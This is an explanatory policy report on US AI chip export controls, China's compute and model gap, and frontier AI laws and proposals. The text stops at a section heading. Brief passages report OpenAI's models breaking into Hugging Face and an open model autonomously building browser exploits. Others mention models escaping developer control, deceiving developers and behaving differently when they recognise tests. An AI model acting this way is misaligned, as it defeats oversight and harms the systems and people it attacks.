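BIS announced the first rules on 7 October 2022. They restricted advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines bound for China, and BIS would normally deny licences for the chips. At first BIS controlled a chip only if it exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 matched the H100's speed in 16-bit calculations.

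In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and added the density test, which brought both modified chips under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement to several dozen countries from which buyers might pass chips on to China. The Wire China reports that the Commerce Department had proposed a more lenient threshold, which would have let Nvidia sell a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, but that the White House and three other agencies refused.

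BIS published these rules without first inviting comments and put most of them into effect quickly. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile machines and components.

In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies cannot build competitive AI chips without it, even if they can make the processors. BIS also applied the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment, but exempted Japan and the Netherlands.

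After news that TSMC might unknowingly have made processors for Huawei, BIS put more responsibility on the foundries. Under a January 2025 rule, a foundry must presume that any advanced processor it makes is a controlled AI chip, so a Chinese company can no longer get around the controls just by having a little-known firm place the order. The foundry can overcome the presumption if a designer that BIS trusts vouches for the chip's performance, or if the packaged chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

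The Biden administration's last step, also in January 2025, was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It would have divided countries into three groups, as Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes. Close allies would have faced almost no restrictions, and countries under an arms embargo would have remained cut off. Each country in between could have received up to the equivalent of 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, or twice as many if its government made an agreement with the United States. A company there could have bought about 1,700 a year without a licence. Large cloud companies could have gained more freedom by meeting security standards, but American cloud companies would have had to keep most of their AI chips in the United States.

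### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

Nvidia and countries outside the favoured group, including India and Israel, complained about the Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, just before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 chip in China, although the chip's total processing performance (TPP) was below the thresholds. By August the government had agreed to license sales of the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In November Trump declined to allow sales to China of the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip.

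In December 2025 Trump approved sales of the H200, which is more powerful than the H20 by a wide margin. Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* puts its processing power at over six times the H20's. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) turned the decision into a rule on 15 January. BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000, its memory can transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was already on sale in the United States. The exporter must also meet several conditions:

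- It must show that sales to China will not delay any order from an American customer or take foundry capacity from American buyers.
- It may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many units of a product as it ships to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

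For example, if Nvidia delivers 600,000 H200s to American customers, it may send up to 300,000 to China. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they must enter the United States for testing before going to China, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff on them. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists this tariff among the terms of the new policy.

A US export licence does not guarantee sales in China. The US government granted H200 licences in May 2026, around the time of a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Nvidia said the licences had attracted little interest. Nvidia earned less than 1 percent of its second-quarter data-centre revenue from H200 sales in China. China had already banned H20 imports to encourage the use of domestic chips.

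### The remote-access rule

Chinese companies could still use restricted chips by renting them in other countries. BIS addressed this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

Export law traditionally governs the transfer of goods, and a company that rents out time on a computer does not transfer the computer. The rule therefore applies to the supply of the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that BIS sets the threshold at a total TPP of 12 million. This is the sum for all the chips that serve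 such customers:

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

That is small by the standards of the leading American developers. According to the Institute for Progress, xAI had 150,000 H100s in its Colossus data centre by June 2025. But 758 H100s could still train a large model. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s. At that rate, 758 chips would need about five months.

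BIS counts data centres that share resources over a network together, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by dividing work between them. A Chinese developer could apparently still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators. This would be more useful for running models or separate experiments than for a single large training run, in which the chips must constantly exchange data.

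Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The operators already have their chips, so the main threat is being denied more. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of existing arrangements could be challenged. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

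The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions or further licence requirements. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in 2025 that smugglers tend to move to other countries when the United States extends controls to one group of countries at a time.

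### Controls on access to models

The government has twice tried to control models as well as chips. The Diffusion Rule covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish them. The rule would have barred companies from storing these weights in countries under an arms embargo, and would have let them export the weights only to companies from close allies, under strict security standards. It did not cover open models, so developers could still have published weights. The government never enforced this control, and the November 2026 rule formally abolished it along with most of the Diffusion Rule.

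A foreign customer can use a closed model without receiving its weights, by sending questions to the developer's servers. *Sovereign by necessity?* describes a June 2026 licence requirement for Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which was the first to restrict this kind of use. The requirement was brief and applied only to one company's models, whereas the chip rules apply to any product above a threshold.

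A government can enforce such a restriction much faster than a chip ban, because Anthropic can close a foreign customer's account in a day, while Nvidia cannot recall a chip it has sold. The restriction harms the developer, which loses customers, and allied countries, which learn that they could lose a service at short notice. It does not slow the developer's research, since Anthropic could have continued to train stronger models for use in the United States.

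### What Congress is considering

BIS can change most of these rules on its own, and several members of Congress want to limit that freedom. In September 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that AI export policy should be set by legislation, not by talks between the administration and China. Senate Republicans had agreed to add two chip bills to a package of amendments to the annual defence bill, according to Roll Call.

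Senator Tom Cotton's bill would require advanced chips to have a mechanism that reports their location. Exporters would have to tell the government if a chip left its intended destination or someone tampered with it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, opposes the idea because foreign customers might conclude that they cannot trust American products. That commercial risk is real, but the bill would make chips easier to track after a sale.

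The other bill, from Senator Pete Ricketts and three colleagues, concerns chipmaking machines. It would direct the government to persuade allied countries to stop their toolmakers from supplying chipmakers in adversary nations. If an ally refused, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's companies. This would end the practice of exempting allies whose controls are looser than the American ones. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, which sells China older machines that print with deep-ultraviolet light.

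A separate measure, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit authority over remote use of controlled chips, so it would no longer have to act through the supply of hardware. The House passed it 369 to 22, according to Introl. On 3 December, Congress was still weighing stricter chip controls in the defence bill, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

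### What the controls are for

The controls' official purpose in 2022 was military. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes China's efforts to modernise its armed forces, including with civilian technology, and the 2023 rule adds that AI models trained on advanced chips could help design weapons. But three weeks before the first rules, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, described a broader aim for technologies such as semiconductors: "We must maintain as large of a lead as possible." Under Trump, the government has also taken a share of the revenue from chip sales and used the controls as leverage in trade talks.

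These purposes can lead to different decisions about the same sale. Suppose Alibaba applies to buy 100,000 H200s. An official who wants only to keep chips from the Chinese military would ask who will use them, and might approve the sale if Alibaba gave reliable assurances. An official who wants to preserve an American lead would worry even about civilian use, because the chips would help Alibaba train better models. An official who wants revenue would approve the sale, and one who wants leverage would wait to see what China offered in return. The January 2026 rule combines several of these aims. It allows sales and brings in tariff revenue, but caps the volume and excludes the newest chips.

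Businesses bear part of the cost of export controls. China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 21 percent in 2022 to 13 percent in 2024. Nvidia's sales in China nearly tripled over that period, but its total sales grew faster.

None of these rules limits how large a model American companies may train, how fast they may improve their models or how many chips they may use at home. Several rules favour domestic development. The H200 rule gives American customers priority, the November rule exempts American companies in the five newly restricted countries, and the Diffusion Rule would have made large American cloud companies keep most of their AI chips in the United States.

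## Have export controls slowed China's AI development?

Export controls limit China's supply of chips, with the broader aim of holding back its AI models. Those models depend on total compute, which is determined by how powerful the chips are as well as how many there are. China is much further behind on some of these measures than on others. In 2026 Huawei is making about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, but Huawei's chips supply less than 4 percent as much compute. Yet in July the best Chinese model was only about five months behind the best American one.

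### Chips and compute

Researchers compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, which means dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100 (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, used this measure to estimate Nvidia's and Huawei's output for 2026. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Nvidia's output at about 25 times Huawei's.

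| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average H100-equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

The measure probably overstates Huawei's output, because its software is less mature and leaves more of the chips' speed unused.

Huawei can make only as many chips as it has memory for, so Epoch AI added up the memory from each source and estimated production of 1.5 million chips. About 750,000 of them use slower memory that Chinese factories can supply. Another 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled earlier, 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign memory before the United States restricted its export in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run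 out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Annual production is only part of China's compute. Chinese companies also own Nvidia chips, imported legally or illegally, and other Chinese firms design AI chips. China has received about 10 percent of the AI compute delivered worldwide since 2022, and the United States 72 percent, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

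The gap between the largest Chinese and American data centres is wider. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that is probably among the largest in China. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much heat the units could remove, and therefore how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales four months before each building opened to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

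The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Two other Chinese sites may match or slightly exceed Horinger. The comparison matters most for very large training runs, which work best when all the chips are close together. A country with many medium-sized data centres could still serve many users and run many smaller experiments.

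### The American lead in months

Epoch AI measures capability with an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. For each benchmark, Epoch estimates how capable a model must be to score 50 percent and how steeply scores rise with capability. It then gives each model the capability score that best fits its benchmark results. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

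The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, as Epoch AI calculates. A gap in points therefore converts to a gap in time as follows:

months = 12 × (gap in points) / 14

A 7-point gap corresponds to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 157.3. The best American model then on the list, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5. The gap was 5.2 points, or about four and a half months.

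Another method is to find when an American model first reached Kimi K3's level. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compared several approaches in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, using a slightly lower preliminary score for Kimi K3.

| Method | Kimi K3's delay in months |
|---|---|
| Points behind Claude Fable 5, at 14 points a year | 4.5 |
| Release dates of the American models scoring just above and just below it | 4.4 to 5.3 |
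| Trend lines fitted to each country's best scores | 6.1 |
| Trend lines on a different index, by Artificial Analysis | 2.9 |

The last figure is lower partly because that index gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models are relatively strong. Moonshot's own comparison was more favourable still, with Kimi K3 beating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks, but none of the 35 tested long documents or hacking.

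Percentages can make the US lead look negligible. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent in October. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 was also about 3 percent below Claude Fable 5, which corresponded to four or five months of progress.

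The lead has probably widened since July. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174. If the best Chinese score had kept rising by 14 points a year after Kimi K3, it would have been about 162 by then, 12 points behind. The formula converts that gap to ten months, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had reached 162 in April, only six and a half months earlier. The formula overstates the delay when the frontier has recently risen faster than 14 points a year. Epoch AI found a similar discrepancy when comparing open and closed models. Open models trailed by an average of 8 points in 2026, or seven months by the formula, but the measured delay was four months.

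A lead of six to ten months would fit the recent record. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. These figures all count from public release, so they exclude any time companies spend using models internally first. Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to its Mythos Preview model for six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026.

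The US lead is short despite a large difference in compute. Epoch AI's rough estimates suggest that OpenAI used about 16 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later and scored only 5 points lower. This is partly because each further gain in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so a follower with far less compute ends up relatively few points behind. Followers can also copy methods that others have already shown to work. Compute more directly affects how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve, which the index doesn't measure.

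### Smuggled chips and rented chips

Smugglers buy restricted chips through companies in third countries and send them on to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China this way in 2024 and 2025. Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025, each weaker than an H100, so smuggling would have added substantially to the supply. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates a higher total, with restricted Nvidia chips in China drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, enough to power about a million H100s and their servers.

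Trade records offer some independent evidence of chip smuggling. Juniewicz points out in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If an eight-chip server costs about $300,000, the $3.2 billion gap would represent roughly 85,000 chips. Smugglers mislabeling shipments could explain the gap, but countries' trade figures also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

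The documented cases are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2023 to 2025. The large totals therefore rest mostly on inference, though few people now dispute that smuggling occurs. Jensen Huang, who said in 2025 that there was no evidence of smuggling, acknowledged that it occurs before a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, according to PBS News.

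Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. Megaspeed, a Singapore-registered company, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). Engineers can use such a data centre without a fast connection to it. In March 2025, some reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to take the finished models home. Fortune (2025) reported that the Malaysian government was checking the story.

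Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together provide almost half of China's AI compute. If so, the controls have restricted Chinese developers much less than intended, and better enforcement could still make a large difference. A government can cut off rented chips within months, but smuggled chips will keep working until they wear out.

Moonshot is an early test of how much rented chips matter. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the company expects the interval between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot's progress would slow from about 14 points a year to 7, and it would fall another six months behind the frontier every year. The forecast comes from people with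 an interest in the outcome, and Moonshot might find other chips or make each release a larger step.

### Distillation

Distillation avoids the chip controls. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model through its public service, then trains its own model on the answers. The developer can also ask the stronger model to grade the weaker model's work. Either way, the developer benefits from compute that another company has already paid for.

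On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Distillation is common in the industry and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones.

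Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many months distillation saves. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports an unnamed American official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. scaling01 found that leading Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the second half of 2025. Distillation could explain this, but so could training aimed at the index's tasks, or the general ease of following a leader.

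Distillation works only while the follower has access to a stronger model, so it can shorten a lead but cannot by itself put the follower ahead. Chip controls don't restrict access to models, but American companies can make distillation harder by detecting suspicious accounts or withholding their best models.

### China's chip industry and the cost to American suppliers

The controls also gave Chinese developers a reason to buy Chinese chips, and the Chinese government has pushed them to do so. In 2024 it set up its third national investment fund for the chip industry, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). It has also kept Nvidia's H20 out of China, so some of the shortage is the government's own choice rather than a result of American rules.

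So far Chinese chips have been more useful for running models than for training them. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. This may be changing. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller chip designer, reported beating Nvidia's H200 on selected measures, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026).

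Studies of the cost to American companies cover more than AI chips. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani and colleagues at the Federal Reserve, examined suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent relative to the market, a combined loss of $130 billion. Their profits, employment and borrowing from banks also fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the suppliers had moved their supply chains to the United States or friendly countries. In *Decoupling Risks* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated that losing the whole Chinese market would cut American chip companies' research spending by about a quarter.

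That second estimate describes a much broader break than the AI rules have caused. Nvidia has also lost less than its exclusion from China might suggest. As long as other customers want more chips than TSMC can make, Nvidia can sell them most of what it would have sold in China. The loss would grow if demand elsewhere fell, or if Huawei used its protected home market to become a strong competitor abroad. Huawei lacks the chips to do so for now. In September 2026 it shelved its foreign sales of AI chips because it could not meet Chinese demand (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

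### What would have happened without the controls?

To know how much the controls slowed China, researchers would have to compare it with a China that had bought chips freely since 2022, and they have no good substitute for that comparison. The first rules came out less than two months before ChatGPT, so there is almost no earlier period of competition between similar products to use as a baseline. An average American lead of seven months could mean that the controls prevented China from catching up, or that American companies would have led anyway because they had more money and an earlier start.

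The controls were also much weaker in practice than on paper. Chinese companies could buy the H800 and later the H20 for much of the time, and could rent better chips until November 2026. A short lead during those years is therefore poor evidence that strict controls would fail.

The best evidence that the controls work comes from manufacturing, where their effects are easiest to trace. SMIC, China's leading foundry, can fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC because it lacks extreme-ultraviolet machines. Huawei cannot make up for weak chips by producing more of them because it cannot get enough foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei. Even if China expanded its production 18-fold by 2030, Huawei would make only 12 to 18 percent as much compute that year as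 Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

Selling better chips would quickly reduce the shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. They would supply more than three times Huawei's 2026 output, although the Chinese government would have to let companies buy them. Chinese developers have also complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026, Chinese technology leaders lowered expectations of overtaking the United States, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

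People who think the controls backfire focus on their long-term effects. Nvidia's software is good partly because the best AI companies have used it for years and reported its faults. The controls push Chinese developers to Huawei instead, and their feedback helps Huawei improve its software and design its next chips, which attract more developers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* suggests that this could lead to a global AI industry centred on China. If that happened, the United States would have gained a few years of advantage but permanently lost both its sales and its choke points.

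This argument is plausible for software but weaker for production. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so extra demand cannot increase its output until it gets more memory. China's government had also been paying for a domestic chip industry since 2014, eight years before the AI rules, and would presumably have continued without them, though the controls may have sped up that effort. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2028, when better software and chip design would count for more.

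Evidence from 2027 should be better than any so far, because the stock of foreign memory will have run out and the rules on rented chips will apply to existing customers from February. If the controls work, companies that relied on rented chips should release major models less often and slow down more than companies with their own data centres. If the controls mostly backfire, Chinese companies should begin to train leading models on domestic chips without falling further behind. Researchers would also need to know how much compute each model took and to allow for the simultaneous American campaign against distillation.

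### A slower follower and a faster frontier

On present evidence, the controls have greatly reduced the compute China can produce and have probably slowed its model development by an unknown number of months. They have not slowed progress at the frontier. Since September 2024, models that reason step by step before answering have raised the best score on Epoch AI's index by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that do not. The compute that companies add worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Bogaart and colleagues, and most of it goes to the United States.

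Recursive self-improvement could increase the difference, because a country with more chips could run more artificial researchers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* places this possibility at the centre of the debate over the controls. It is a reason to tighten them for anyone who wants the United States to stay ahead. But tighter controls on China would not address the main source of danger for people worried about how fast the most capable systems are improving, because American companies build those systems.

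A delay also does not keep dangerous abilities out of Chinese models permanently. In tests that Epoch AI reported in November 2026, GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked without human help, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. The controls may have given software companies a few more months to prepare for a model like GLM 5.3, but anyone can now download it.

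## What can legislation on frontier development require, and of whom?

Export controls leave American developers free to work as fast as they can. Governments can regulate these companies directly, through the law of the places where they are based or sell their products. The possible duties, from weakest to strongest, are to:

1. Publish a safety framework, which explains how the developer looks for dangerous capabilities and what it does when it finds them.
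2. Report serious incidents to an authority.
3. Let outside auditors check the safety measures.
4. Obtain approval before releasing a model.
5. Obtain approval before training a model.
6. Observe a speed limit, even if every model passes its tests.

Under the first three duties, the developer still decides whether to go ahead. An approval rule gives that decision to the government, and the developer must show that its model is safe enough. Some laws and bills instead let the government stop a model it finds dangerous. That power is weaker than approval because work continues until officials notice a problem and can justify stepping in.

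California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have enacted some or all of the first three duties. China requires something close to approval before release, mainly to control the content that models produce. None of them requires approval before training or limits speed.

### The state laws

The three state laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later modifications such as fine-tuning. That many operations would take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips about a month at 40 percent of their top speed. The main duties fall on large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

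California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The law lists three ways this could happen: a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

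SB 53 lets each developer choose its own risk thresholds and sets no maximum level of risk. A lenient framework is therefore legal as long as the developer describes it honestly and follows it.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Training operations | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
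| Revenue threshold for full duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Annual audit from 2028 | Commission can evaluate models |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

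Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's legislature had gone further in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the original RAISE Act, but lawmakers removed it in negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul.

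SB 53's incident-reporting rules have a large gap. A developer that loses control of a model must report it only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, or if the model deceived the developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the company may have had no duty to report the break-in. The fines are also small, since $3 million is less than three hours' revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

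### The European Union's rules

The EU AI Act of 2024 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document how it built the model, summarise the training data and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed or will pass that threshold. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

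This threshold is a tenth of the American one, but an efficient developer can still stay below it. Researchers estimate training operations by multiplying six by the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and by the number of tokens in the training data. For DeepSeek's V3, the published figures give

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

or about a third of the European threshold. V3 was nevertheless competitive with leading American models when it came out. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, which the American state laws do not allow.

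A voluntary code of practice fills in the Act's details and gives companies that follow it an accepted way to show that they comply. It sets deadlines for incident reports, from two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model's availability in the European market or withdraw it. For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the largest fine would be about $300 million, 100 times the largest fine in New York. But a developer that withdrew its model from Europe could keep training the next one elsewhere.

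### Models used only inside the company

Recursive self-improvement would take place in a developer's own data centres, so a law that applies only at release could miss it.

The state laws cover internal use. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages the catastrophic risks of models its staff use, and California also requires it to send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. These duties give officials some information about what is happening inside the company, but no power to stop it.

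The EU's position is less clear. The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Its preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, but makes an exception for models used before release solely for research and development. A developer could argue that this exception covers a model that writes the code for its successor. The Commission could reply that the exception was meant for research on a model, not for research that the model itself carries out. Until a court decides, a developer that keeps its best model for internal research can reasonably argue that the main European duties do not yet apply.

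### Amodei's five principles

Amodei has come to favour stronger duties as models have improved. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required little more than disclosure. Amodei explained in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody knew at the time what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real problems. In the same essay he called for mandatory testing and a government power to block deployment, and in November he called for that power to cover training too.

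Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the November proposal, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Risk assessments. A company would assess each frontier model when it starts training it or using it internally. It would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with evaluators or regulators.
2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public were unacceptable.
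3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company would have to admit outside evaluators like those already working at Anthropic.
4. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Pacing the frontier. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, put the proposed wait at 60 to 90 days. Suppose that a developer finishes a new model every 120 days. The previous model makes its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it three times as fast. With no wait, research always runs at three times the unaided speed. With a wait of w days, the average is

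(2w + 3(120 − w)) / 120.

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would lower the average to about 2.9, a 60-day wait to 2.5 and a 90-day wait to 2.25. In this example, the proposed law would slow research by a sixth to a quarter.

The wait would have a modest effect at today's speed but would prevent an extreme acceleration if AI systems began to build their successors. If a company must wait 60 days before using each model to help develop the next, it can produce at most about six generations a year this way. With a 90-day wait, the limit is four. A company could try to avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "significantly" more capable. Evaluators would also have to check which models the company's staff were using.

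In September, Amodei had suggested two methods for the fifth principle. The government could limit the compute companies use for capabilities research, or it could block models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching safety and security. According to Parekh, he now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. A compute limit is easier to check, but it would slow a careful company as much as a careless one. Capability thresholds need reliable tests, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

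Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. Such a licence raises a further difficulty, because nobody can test a model before it exists. Officials would have to rely on forecasts from smaller models, or approve training in stages and test the unfinished model at each stage.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* first proposes a simpler measure, a mandatory temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. The group thinks the US government could require this now with almost no preparation and replace it with more refined rules later. OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman, who published a proposal on the same day as Amodei, want shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only after proving their safeguards work. Parekh notes that the proposal doesn't specify a role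 for government or a means of enforcement.

### The charge of regulatory capture

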